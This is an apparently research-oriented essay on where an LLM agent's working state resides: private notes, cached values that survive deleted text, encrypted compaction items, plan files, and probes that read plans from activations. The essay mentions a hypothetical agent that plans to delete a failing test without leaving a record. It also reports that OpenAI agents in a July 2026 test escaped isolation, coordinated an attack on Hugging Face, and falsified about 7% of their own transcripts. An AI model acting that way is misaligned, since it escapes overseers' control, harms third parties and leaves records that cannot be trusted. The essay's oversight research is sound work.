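Sometimes the history does not contain the necessary information. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a game played in November 2025, in which Google's Gemini 3 had to think of a word and the researchers had to guess its letters. The summary of Gemini's reasoning shows that it chose "galaxy", and it then displayed six blanks. When the researchers asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned again, this time with the word "jungle", and answered no. The chat interface had not carried the first word over to the second turn. The versions of ChatGPT and Claude available at the time also played as if they had chosen a word, and said only when asked that they had none written down.

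Baldelli and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable for any agent that can use only the public conversation. Let H be the conversation so far, x the new question and s the secret word. The rules of the game fix the correct reply as R(s, H, x). An agent without private memory draws its reply y from

π(y | H, x),

a probability distribution in which s does not appear. After the six blanks, both "galaxy" and "jungle" fit the conversation. The correct answer to the question about A is yes for one word and no for the other, but the agent's distribution is the same in both cases. It cannot be certain to give the right answer in both, and choosing at random does not help. It could fix the word by writing it in the conversation, but that would give the secret away.

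To test this, the researchers used hangman and a second game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness. A simple program asked the questions. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness. The five candidates included the revealed secret, and all fitted the answers so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the secret it had revealed, reject the other four candidates, and not have given the secret away earlier. The researchers ran each game 50 times with each of four open models: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 32 and 235 billion.

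With only the public conversation, the models passed 2–12% of the hangman games. Four existing memory systems, which save information from a conversation and retrieve it later, did no better (0–14%) because they saved the wrong information. For example, one stored the letters the user wanted to guess but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation. When the researchers kept all the model's private reasoning, the pass rate rose to 82–98%.

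A short private note worked about as well. The model updated the note after every turn, and the scaffold placed it in the next prompt without showing it to the user. A typical note contained the secret word, such as "planet", the letters guessed so far and the number of lives left. When the model rewrote the whole note each time, it passed 76–100% of the hangman games. The notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. When the model could decide whether to update the note, the pass rate was only 12–78%, evidently because it did not update the note reliably.

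The results for the patient game were less consistent. With a private note updated on every turn, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of the games but Qwen3 32B passed only 18%. Qwen3 32B often named the illness during the conversation, which a private note does not prevent. With one of the existing memory systems, GPT-OSS 120B passed 50%, compared with 26% without any memory.

The proof covers only secrets that the model could have chosen differently, and a model might always choose the same one. Baldelli and colleagues found that their models had strong favourites, such as "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B, and note that a model that always picks the most probable token would choose the same word whenever it received the same prompt. If it could also arrive at that word again on each later turn, it could play a consistent game without storing the word anywhere. In practice, favourites did not help much. Without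 a private note, GPT-OSS 120B passed only 12% of the hangman games.

A plan can persist in the same way. Suppose that during one call the renaming agent decides to delete the failing test later, writes nothing about the decision, and loses its reasoning before the next call. The decision is then not stored in the text or in any file, nor in cached values if the server can recompute them from that text. But the prompt still contains the failing test and the instruction to make the suite pass, which may lead the model to the same decision again. A supervisor could then see the agent pursue the same plan over several calls and find no record of it.

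## What does the key-value cache hold that the text does not?

As long as the server keeps every token the model has processed, the cache holds nothing extra. The keys and values at a given position depend only on the network's weights and on the tokens up to that position. With fixed weights, the cache entry at position i is therefore

Cᵢ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ),

where x₁ to xᵢ are those tokens. If the server loses the entry, it can run the same tokens through the network and get it back. The model may have picked some of them at random, but this makes no difference, because the recomputation starts from the tokens it actually picked.

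The recomputed numbers can differ slightly from the originals, but these differences carry no information about the task. They arise because computers round the results of arithmetic, and a server may add the same numbers in a different order when it is handling more requests. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, after which the two runs diverge.

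The provider of a hosted model can do this recomputation, but the operator (the person or company running the agent) usually cannot, because operators do not have the weights and may not have all of the text. Anthropic, for example, returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with each request.

By the same formula, the cache can hold something extra after the server deletes part of the text. Suppose the model reads a long passage T and writes a summary M, and the server then deletes T but keeps the entries for M. Those entries are still f(T, M), whereas recomputing them from the remaining text would give f(M), with no contribution from T. The remaining text therefore no longer determines what is in the cache.

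### How much an entry could hold

Qwen3-8B is a small open model from Alibaba. According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, it has 36 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, so one token takes up

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers.

At 16 bits per number, the token's cache entry takes up about 1.18 million bits, or 144 kilobytes. That is nearly 70,000 times the roughly 17 bits needed to identify the token in a vocabulary of 151,936.

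This ratio measures storage capacity and gives little indication of how much information the cache holds. An entry cannot contain more information about the conversation than the text that produced it. Filling an entry's 1.18 million bits would take about 68,500 completely unpredictable tokens, but the configuration allows only 40,960 positions. The model may also use very little of an entry's information when it processes later tokens. To find out how much it uses, researchers have to remove the extra information and measure the effect.

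### Summaries that keep their cached values

In *MEMENTO* (2026), Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe a system in which this is possible. They trained several open models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each block. To make the training data, they split and summarised 228,000 reasoning traces with the help of another language model. Blocks in this data average about 1,150 tokens and mementos average 194.

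One problem was about sequences of whole numbers that start at 4, increase by a fixed amount and include both 24 and 34. In its first memento, Qwen3-32B wrote the formula for the terms and the four possible increases (1, 2, 5 and 10), but left out the discussion that led to them.

Generation goes through a repeating cycle:

1. The model writes a block of reasoning. It can attend to the problem, the earlier mementos and the block so far.
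2. It writes a memento while the whole block is still in the cache, so the memento's cache entries depend on the block as well as on the memento's own words.
3. The server deletes the block's entries and keeps the memento's.
4. The model begins the next block, with no access to the text of any finished block.

The purpose is to save memory. On a set of mathematics contests, Qwen3-8B's largest cache was 1.08 gigabytes, compared with 2.82 gigabytes for a version trained on the original, undivided traces. Accuracy fell from 49.2% to 45.1%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.4% and the largest cache to 1.48 gigabytes.

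### Same summaries, new cache

Kontonis and colleagues tested whether the kept entries mattered by running Qwen3-8B in two ways on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. One run followed the normal cycle. In the other, the server discarded the cache after each memento and recomputed it from the problem and the mementos written so far. This left the mementos' text unchanged, but their cache entries no longer depended on the deleted blocks.

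Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, so the kept values pass the test for working state. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the cached values carry substantial information that the mementos do not.

The researchers ran each problem 64 times in the normal condition but only eight times with restarts. Eight runs of 30 problems give 240 answers, with a sampling error of about three percentage points. The 15-point gap is too large to attribute to sampling error, but its exact size is uncertain, and it comes from one model and one contest.

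It is less clear how much of the gap comes from lost information. In training, the model could always attend to a block while processing that block's memento, so it had never worked from recomputed entries. It may have done worse partly because they were unfamiliar. Other researchers have trained models to continue from text alone, as *MEMENTO* notes, but the restart test did not include such a model. A fairer comparison would train one version with kept entries and another with restarts, then test each the way it was trained.

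The runs also diverge after the first restart, because the model then reasons from different cache entries and can write different blocks and mementos. The 15 points therefore measure the effect of restarting throughout a solution, including any worse mementos that result.

### A passcode in a deleted block

The restart test does not show what the kept entries contain, so Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of saved reasoning traces. They then ran the traces through the model, with each finished block hidden from later text as usual. The passcode was unrelated to the mathematics, and the mementos contained no mention of it.

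They then trained probes, here small neural networks, to predict the five digits from the cache entries of a single memento. They used 15,000 examples for each of two models. No passcode appeared in both the training and the validation data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising whole passcodes. Guessing gets 10% of the digits right.

Memento 2 summarises the block that contains the passcode, and the model could attend to that block while processing the memento. The model could no longer attend to the block when it reached memento 3. The table gives the share of digits that the probe predicted correctly from the cache entries of the fourth layer, the last layer, or both.

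| Model and memento | Fourth layer | Last layer | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, memento 2 | 51.6% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, memento 3 | 10.8% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, memento 2 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, memento 3 | 12.8% | 22.4% | 23.0% |

As a control, the researchers also probed memento 1, which comes before the passcode and so cannot contain information about it. Accuracy was at chance, so the results for memento 3 do not come from a flaw that would let a probe succeed on any memento.

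The digits reached memento 3 through other cache entries. Memento 2 attended to the passcode, and later tokens attended to memento 2. Each time information passes from one token to another, it moves up at least one layer. The digits needed two such moves to reach memento 3, which helps explain why the probe found almost nothing there in the fourth layer.

Cached information never moves back down the layers, so keeping cache entries does not give the model more layers to work with or increase its opaque serial depth.

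The signal in memento 3 is weak. If errors on the five digits were independent, a probe with 26.7% accuracy would get a whole passcode right about once in 700 attempts. At the 65.2% accuracy for memento 2, it would succeed about 12% of the time. A supervisor trying to recover a particular deleted fact with a probe of this kind would usually fail.

Kontonis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a tiny four-layer transformer, which they trained to add up digits across ten blocks. The probe's accuracy was 26.2% one block after the digits and 21.4% two blocks after them, and it was still slightly above chance seven blocks later. As training continued, the model's accuracy on the task rose from 77% to 95%, but the amount of leaked information hardly changed. The researchers infer that the leak comes from the transformer's design, not from anything the model learned to do. However, the earliest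 version they compared had already learned most of the task, so the comparison does not cover an untrained network.

A probe can find digits that the model never uses. The passcode was irrelevant to the problem, and nobody tested whether it affected the answer. The restart test did measure an effect on the answers, but it did not identify the information responsible. Together the experiments make it plausible that a model can rely on facts from deleted text, but neither traces a particular fact from a deleted block to a later decision.

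The readable summaries could also become less informative over time. In *MEMENTO*, people can at least read an ordinary-language summary of each block. Kontonis and colleagues contrast this with methods that compress a passage into special tokens with no ordinary meaning. In those methods, only the cached values carry the passage's content, so a supervisor would have no summary to check.

### What current products do when they shorten the context

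Whether this applies to a deployed agent depends on how the server shortens the agent's context. The server can recompute the cache from the shortened text, as in the restart test, or keep values it computed before the deletion. Anthropic documents which method its products use more clearly than OpenAI does.

According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary on the server to replace the older turns of the conversation. Developers can request this at any time, set a token count that triggers it automatically, or write their own summarisation code instead. In every case, the cache resets at the point of compaction, as Anthropic's *preserved thinking* explains. The server then has to process the summary and everything after it without reusing the old cache. The model continues from the words of the summary, without the values cached when it wrote them.

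The same applies when Anthropic's server removes old tool results without writing a summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces them with a short notice before the prompt reaches Claude. By default, it starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. Replacing a result invalidates the cache from that point on, so the server has to compute new entries.

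The deleted results may include the renaming agent's failed test on file 23, while the message in which the agent rewrote step 4 remains. That message still contains the instruction to leave names in incoming messages unchanged. But the message's new cache entries contain nothing from the test output except what the remaining text repeats. If the output also included the name of the other company's system and no later message mentioned it, the model can no longer get that name from its context.

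The developer's copy of the conversation still includes the deleted results, so it differs from what Claude received. The server reports how many results it removed, but anyone who ignores those reports and runs the full copy through the model will get activations that did not occur in the original run. This matters for monitors trained on replayed transcripts.

Anthropic also restricts how developers can combine old reasoning with an edited history. On its newer models, a signature ties each encrypted reasoning block to the exact text that came before it. If the developer changes an earlier message, the server rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the affected reasoning. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that the check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wants to prevent people from reusing reasoning under different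 and possibly malicious instructions. Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments illustrate this danger, as swapped traces led models to move locked files. The check does not apply to deletions by Anthropic's own server, so a reasoning block can outlast the tool result it was based on. The block then carries information forward as text that the operator cannot read.

OpenAI's service returns an encrypted item that carries forward what OpenAI calls "key prior state and reasoning". The item is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In OpenAI's example of a compacted conversation, the user's original request remains in plain text beside the encrypted item. A post in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes earlier documentation saying that user messages were kept word for word, while the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning went into the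 item.

OpenAI does not specify whether the item contains encrypted text, vectors or both. The earlier documentation's claim that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" is consistent with all three. Text seems more likely, because the current guide also calls the result a summary that the model produces. Raw cache entries would also be very large to send back with later requests, as the developer must do with the item. Qwen3-8B's entries for a 194-token summary would take up about 29 megabytes. A compressed set of vectors could be much smaller, however, so size does not rule out vectors. Whatever the item contains, part of the agent's working state passes through the operator's computer in a form the operator cannot inspect.

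Claude Code may be an exception to Anthropic's usual practice. *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, an unofficial description of the program, reports that Claude Code can delete old tool results directly from the server's cache without invalidating the rest. If so, the entries for later messages would still reflect the deleted results, much as a memento's entries reflect its block. The author inferred the deletion from the program's behavior, without confirmation from Anthropic, and did not test whether the later entries retain any information from the deleted results.

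According to the same description, the cache has probably expired after a break of more than an hour, so Claude Code instead replaces old tool results in its own copy of the conversation, and the server starts again from the shortened text. An agent could then lose information because its user took a long break, with no sign of the loss in the visible conversation. Nobody has measured whether this affects the agent's work.

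Keeping old values also makes a server harder to run. Servers normally reuse cache entries when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. This is safe only if the same text always produces the same entries, which is no longer true when a passage is removed from the middle but the values computed while it was present are kept. Kontonis and colleagues had to turn off this reuse in their own software. Doing so would be expensive for a provider whose agents re-send nearly the same prompt hundreds of times, so such a provider has a reason to restart from text.

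A provider could reproduce even the kept values later, but it would need the original tokens and a record of when the server deleted each passage, not just the shortened conversation. The passcode experiment did this by running saved traces, including the deleted blocks, through the model and hiding each block at the right point.

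## What happens to a plan or program that the agent keeps in files and runs with tools?

A file is usually easy for people to read, unlike cached values or an encrypted reasoning block, but the agent may be working from a different copy. Once the renaming agent has saved plan.md and rename.py, its next step can depend on those files, on an older copy in the context window, or on a process that is already running.

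### From plan to action

The agent creates plan.md with a tool call that contains the plan's full text. That text stays in the model's context, and the model continues to work from it after the scaffold executes the call. The file affects only the people and programs that read it, including any later session of the agent that starts without this conversation.

Suppose a colleague opens plan.md and adds "leave the billing folder alone until Friday" to step 4. The model's input still contains the old copy of the plan, so the agent may go on to rename a field in the billing folder. If it then saves a revised plan based on that copy, it erases the colleague's line without having read it.

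The edit reaches the model when the agent prints the file and the scaffold adds the output to the prompt. The context window then contains both versions of step 4, and attention can draw on either in every later forward pass. Which version the agent follows now depends on the model. It should follow the newer one, but Mouseli and Moayedi's models sometimes acted on a stale note that a later message had made wrong.

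If the agent follows the new version, it still has to change rename.py to match, because the next run will use the script on disk. Python reads the whole script before running it, so the process works from its own copy in memory. If the agent corrects rename.py during a run, the correction takes effect only in the next run.

### A file name without the contents

After compaction, the model's context may contain only a short instruction such as "continue with step 4 of plan.md". Because the plan's text is not in the context, the model's activations are the same whatever the file contains. A probe might detect that the agent is about to open plan.md, but it cannot detect the colleague's line. At most it could detect the model's guess about the contents, which may be good if the rest of the conversation is informative.

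Programs raise the same problem, because the command "python rename.py" consists of the same tokens whether the script renames a field or deletes the test suite. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the conversation, the script's text may still be in the context, but that text is out of date if a colleague or another agent has since changed the file.

### A counter that never reaches the model

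Suppose rename.py retries after a failed write, mistakenly adds one to its loop counter twice, and skips file 31. It still prints "done", so the model receives the same output as it would after a correct run, and its next forward pass is the same, even though one file still has the old field name.

The loop counter passes the test for working state, because changing it changes what the agent does to the files. If the script printed the counter after each file, the scaffold would add those numbers to the context. They would only record the loop's progress, and changing them in the context would not affect the loop.

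### Task lists, notes and sub-agents

Coding agents combine several kinds of external plan. In a task list, like the one in Anthropic's experimental system, the finished items are mostly a log and the unfinished ones are instructions. A script like rename.py is also a plan, but a computer can run it without any further model calls. When the scaffold re-reads files after compaction, as Claude Code does, the model is less likely to be left with only a file's name.

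An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a separate series of model calls with its own context window. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early design in which a model in one programming session can start another for a subtask. The sessions share no variables, so the first passes arguments to the second, which returns an answer.

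The sub-agent's work therefore depends on what the first agent writes in its request. If the renaming agent asks a sub-agent to replace user_id throughout a folder but omits the exception for incoming messages, the sub-agent may cause the same test failure again, even though the correct rule is in both plan.md and the first agent's context. Likewise, if the sub-agent takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it in its report, the first agent's context will contain no record of it.

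### Recursive Language Models

In most agents, the user's request at least enters the context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even that outside. Their scaffold starts a Python session that runs each piece of code as it arrives and keeps the variables for the next piece. It stores the user's prompt, which can be millions of tokens long, in one of those variables. The main model, called the root, receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length, its opening words and how to access the rest. The scaffold then repeats a cycle:

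1. The root model writes some code.
2. The session runs the code and updates its variables.
3. The scaffold adds the code to the root model's context, together with a shortened version of anything the code printed.
4. If the code has marked a variable as the final answer, the scaffold returns its contents to the user. Otherwise the cycle starts again.

The code can call a language model like an ordinary function. A loop of a few lines can cut the prompt into 1,000 pieces, send each to a sub-model, and store the replies in a list. Each sub-model has its own context and forward passes, and the root model doesn't have to read any of the replies. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the sub-agents in products such as Claude Code, where the model has to write each request itself, which limits how many tasks it can delegate.

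In one run, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival, using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. Its code searched all of them for keywords and printed a few words around each match. One match looked promising, so the code sent that document to a sub-model, stored the reply in a variable called answer6, and printed it. After two more calls to check the name, GPT-5 answered correctly, at a total cost of eight cents. Nearly all of the 8.3 million tokens affected the result only through the keyword search and never entered a model.

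The answer can also bypass the root model. In another run, the final answer was a list of 10,731 pairs of users. The code printed only the total and the first five pairs, then returned the variable containing the whole list. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses a version of this scaffold that cuts off printed output after 20,000 characters per piece of code and gives the model a function that lists the session's variables. This function is useful because the model may overlook the code that created the variables or no longer have all of it in its context.

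Zhang and colleagues compared the method with other scaffolds on four tasks: questions about large collections of code, research questions answered from 1,000 documents, questions that require classifying and counting nearly every line of a text, and a version of the third task whose answer is a list of pairs. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100.

| Scaffold | Code (up to 4.2M tokens) | Research (6–11M) | Counting (131K) | Pairs (32K) |
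|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; prompt in the context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode; prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold without sub-models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive scaffold with sub-models | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On the two tasks with the longest prompts, most of the benefit came from moving the prompt out of the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored zero on the research questions when it received the documents directly and 94.0 when they were in a file. The latter score was slightly higher than the recursive scaffold's. Claude Code, running the older Claude Opus 4.1, improved from zero to 84.0 with the same change.

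The pairs task, by contrast, has 32,000 tokens, which fit easily in GPT-5's context window, but the model needed a way to do a great deal of work on them. The recursive scaffold scored 43.9 even without sub-models, so building the answer with code and variables accounted for much of the gain. Allowing sub-models to start their own sessions, up to three levels deep, raised the score to 76.0.

Deeper nesting sometimes lowered scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 66.0 on the code questions without sub-models to 44.0 at three levels. It made more syntax errors than GPT-5, and at greater depth the sub-models made them too. It also confused variables with their contents. The scaffold had one command for returning text and another for returning a variable's contents. In the runs that the researchers collected as training data, 16% of turns misused the first command and 13%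 misused the second.

A stored result may also have no effect. In one run on the pairs task, Qwen3-Coder built its answer in variables during the first cycle, then made many more calls to sub-models and never used what it had stored. Someone inspecting the session would have found a finished answer, but it no longer met the test for working state.

### A plan that a loop can follow

Zhang and colleagues also used their scaffold to store and carry out an explicit plan on LongCoT-Mini, a benchmark of long problems whose parts depend on one another. They instructed GPT-5.2 to keep two variables, plan and answers, throughout. On the first turn, a sub-model divided the problem into parts and listed which other parts each one needed. A loop then found every part whose requirements already had answers, sent those parts to sub-models, and stored the results. The researchers also instructed the root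 model to check each answer before using it and not to rely on numbers recalled from earlier turns.

GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems on its own, 50.6% with the recursive scaffold, and 65.6% with the scaffold and these instructions. With similar instructions but no scaffold, it solved only 28.6%. The method evidently needed somewhere to keep the partial answers and a program to work through them. But the researchers designed this method, and the model did not always find a good one for itself. With the scaffold but no instructions, its score on the mathematics problems dropped from 26.0% to 5.6%.

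In this system, the loop checks the two variables to determine which part comes next. The root model writes the loop but does not have to keep the plan in its context or attend to it at each step. The variables disappear when the session ends unless the code saves them, so a supervisor would have to inspect them while the session was still running to find out how far the plan had got.

### Planning files that did not help

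No loop carries out an ordinary notes file, so the file can affect the work only if the model reads it and acts on it. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families answer planning questions. The questions came from ACPBench Hard, a benchmark with 130 questions for each of eight tasks. They concern small formal worlds, such as one in which planes deliver packages.

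Five of the tasks deal with a particular situation or plan. The model has to list the actions that are possible now, work out what an action changes, choose a good next action, find the first impossible step in a plan, or remove unnecessary steps. The other three require the model to consider everything that could happen and determine whether a fact can ever become true, whether an action can ever become possible, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan.

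The models worked under three conditions. They answered directly, or reasoned in writing first, or worked inside OpenCode with permission only to read and write files. In the third condition, the instructions asked the model to search systematically and keep four records:

- frontier.md, for the situations and moves still to be examined;
- visited.md, for what it had already checked;
- dead_ends.md, for the possibilities it had ruled out, with reasons; and
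- candidate_answers.md, for each answer it had considered and whether it was valid.

The model wrote its final answer in a fifth file. Each question had a fresh folder and a limit of 20 minutes.

Across all the tasks, seven of the eight models with a working file setup did no better with files than with written reasoning alone. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B answered 47.8% correctly when it replied directly, 62.0% when it reasoned first, and 53.6% when it kept the files.

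The records kept in files helped least where the researchers had most reason to expect a benefit. A statistical analysis of the answers suggested that the benchmark measures two separate abilities, roughly working out what single actions do and surveying what is possible overall. The records were supposed to help with the second. Qwen3.5-27B with files answered 96.5% of questions correctly in the quarter that required this ability least, and 1.0% in the quarter that required it most. Reasoning without files also failed on nearly all of the hardest questions, so the results on those questions cannot show whether the files made a small difference.

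In an earlier run, an agent wrote itself a note and failed to act on it. The agent had to name an action that could never become possible. It correctly noted that planes can fly only between airports, but it inferred which places were airports from where the plane started instead of using the list in the problem. It then wrote a reminder to check whether any other location could be an airport, but it never checked, and it answered with a flight that was possible from the start. Anyone reading the record would have expected the agent to make that check.

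Further tests examined how well a model uses a record it did not have to produce. For the questions about whether a fact can ever become true, the researchers used planning software to compute which facts were reachable and put the list in Qwen3.5-27B's prompt. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 70.0%. A list that covered only about half of the reachable facts lowered accuracy to 36.9%, probably because the model assumed that missing facts could never become true. A list altered to support the wrong answer reduced accuracy by 22.8 percentage points, while irrelevant text of the same length had no clear effect.

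When the model had to compute the list itself by writing a program, it got only 35.4% of these questions right, compared with 56.9% for reasoning alone. Most of the errors came from programs that described the problem incorrectly or searched it badly. Across all eight tasks, the program produced a correct result for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly, but incorrect results misled it.

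These results do not show that planning files are useless in general. The largest models had 27 billion parameters, and in the file condition they could not run code or use search tools. The questions were also short enough that the model's context probably still contained most of what it had written to the files, so the files added bookkeeping but little storage. A coding agent that works for days and repeatedly loses its context has more to gain from planning files. Huang and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to the models, questions and tools they tested.

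### State shared between agents

If several agents can write to the same store, a plan can pass between them and outlast the agent that made it. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

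About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that started the board. The older agent gave it a file of unfinished work, and the newcomer became one of the main coordinators. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Such an agent's transcript may contain an instruction whose purpose is explained only in another agent's transcript.

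With so many writers, the agents repeatedly faced the problem of the colleague's edit to plan.md. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents developed conventions such as "owner", "HOLD" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared infrastructure, but these did not always work, and some agents came into conflict.

Some agents set up automatic routines that sent information to the board after their own runs had ended, so part of the shared state kept changing without them. But most of the stored plans needed active agents to carry them out. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified, and activity related to the attack then fell sharply. The attack had also produced little that the agents could use, which contributed to the decline.

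The investigators had a copy of the messages and files on the main board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. This record was incomplete because the agents also communicated elsewhere and a small part of their activity was missing from the data, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of the messages. Some agents had also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The investigators found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

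## How much of a plan can a probe read from a single forward pass?

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified the commands in their own transcripts. A supervisor who can read an agent's activations might therefore prefer to look for its plan there. But a probe can only detect what its builders chose in advance to look for, in the activations they selected.

A network with dozens of layers produces too many activation vectors over a long prompt for a probe to use them all, so researchers usually pick a few token positions and try several layers. The last token before the model starts its answer is a common choice, because attention there can draw on the whole prompt. Researchers fit a probe for each layer, use one set of tasks to choose the best layer, and measure that probe's accuracy on tasks they used for neither fitting nor selection.

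None of these test tasks can appear in the probe's training data. Two steps of the same task share most of their text, so a probe trained on step 11 could do well on step 12 just by identifying the task. In their file-lock experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi set aside 150 of 500 whole episodes for testing.

### Fitting a plan into a probe's answers

A linear probe scores every answer on a fixed list and picks the one with the highest score. This works for a question such as "which of the five steps is the agent working on?", but few plans fit such a list. The renaming plan has five steps, and another task may need nine. In the renaming plan, step 3 refers to the script from step 2, and step 4 repeats an action for each file, with an exception for incoming messages added after the failed test. If every whole plan were a separate answer, most answers would have only one training example, and the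 probe could never pick a plan that wasn't in its training data.

One solution is to train a separate probe for each future step, up to some maximum. Each probe then needs only a list of possible actions, but the predictions may not form a coherent plan. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go up and then right, or right and then up. Each probe gives the two directions equal probability, so combining their top predictions may produce "up, up", which is neither route.

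Researchers can also give the probe part of the question as input. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that takes an activation vector and the coordinates of one grid cell, and predicts what is in that cell. Running the probe for every cell produces a map, and the same probe works on grids of 49 to 225 cells.

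For trees, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. They wanted to know whether a model's activations encode the grammar of a sentence, which linguists can draw as a tree that connects the words. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe learns one matrix B that brings

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

as close as possible to the distance between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are their activation vectors. Because it compares two words at a time, it works for sentences of any length, and researchers can rebuild the tree from the distances.

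Training a structural probe on the steps of plan.md would require an activation vector for each step. The probe might show how the written steps depend on one another, but it could not find steps the model has not yet written. The plan is also not quite a tree, because two paths connect steps 1 and 4. Steps 3 and 4 both need the list of files from step 1, and step 4 also needs the result of step 3.

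The most flexible probe is a sequence decoder, a small network that receives activations and produces a list of actions. But a decoder this flexible may compute a plan itself, and researchers could then mistakenly attribute that plan to the model.

### Reading the next moves of an agent

Arghal and colleagues used a sequence decoder to look for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model receives the whole grid, including the walls, its own position and the goal, and must reach the goal by the shortest route. It reasons, then outputs a single move up, down, left or right. The scaffold updates the grid and calls the model again.

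The decoder received the activations of three tokens at one layer and had to predict the next ten moves. The researchers trained it once on tokens from just before the model starts reasoning and once on tokens from just before the model gives its move. They used 3,000 runs for training and 300 for testing.

They took two precautions against the decoder solving the maze itself. The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it could not use its first prediction to work out the next. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, because one that did its own planning should improve with size. The two-layer decoder did best overall.

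That decoder predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.49% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was much less accurate over longer sequences. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. After reasoning, it was more accurate than before on sequences of up to four moves but less accurate on longer ones.

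Random guessing gets five moves right only about once in 1,000 attempts, but a decoder can beat that by learning what routes usually look like, since sensible routes do not double back and often go straight for several cells. A harder baseline to beat would be a program that receives only the text of the grid. The agent's moves were optimal about 87% of the time, so a path-finding program could often predict the next move without any activations, although sometimes more than one move is optimal.

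The gain from reasoning also depends on the decoder. With a one-layer decoder instead of a two-layer one, reasoning raised accuracy on the next move only from 45.5% to 50.6%. Even 66.49% is lower than one might expect, given that the model assigns its chosen move a probability close to 1 by the end of its reasoning. The text written so far almost determines the move, but the three tokens need not contain it, because attention can retrieve the move from the reasoning trace when the model writes its answer.

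Reasoning had the opposite effect on the map of the grid. The map probe identified about 75% of cells correctly before reasoning and 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the general layout towards the next move. Token position may also matter, since the tokens probed before reasoning come straight after the grid, while the tokens probed after reasoning follow other text.

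Even in the earlier maps, the probe often missed walls, though it usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions. To test whether these maps could explain the agent's mistakes, the researchers ran a path-finding program on them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Some of this agreement could be chance, because an inaccurate map can make many moves look reasonable.

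The results are harder to interpret for longer plans. The decoder's training labels were the moves that the agent later made, but the model chose each of those moves in a separate call, with new reasoning and some randomness. If the decoder gets the fifth move wrong, it may have missed the model's plan, the model may have changed the plan, or the model may not have planned that far ahead.

The decoder's estimates of the route's length had a median error of one step. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence of a coarse plan beyond the next move. But the average route had about five steps, and they do not report how well a decoder would do if it always guessed five.

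### What fine-tuned planners encode

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) used separate probes instead of a sequence decoder in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write complete plans in two small formal worlds. In Blocksworld, a robot arm builds a given stack by moving one block at a time. In Logistics, a plane delivers packages. Models trained only on plans reached the goal in 97–100% of new problems of sizes seen in training.

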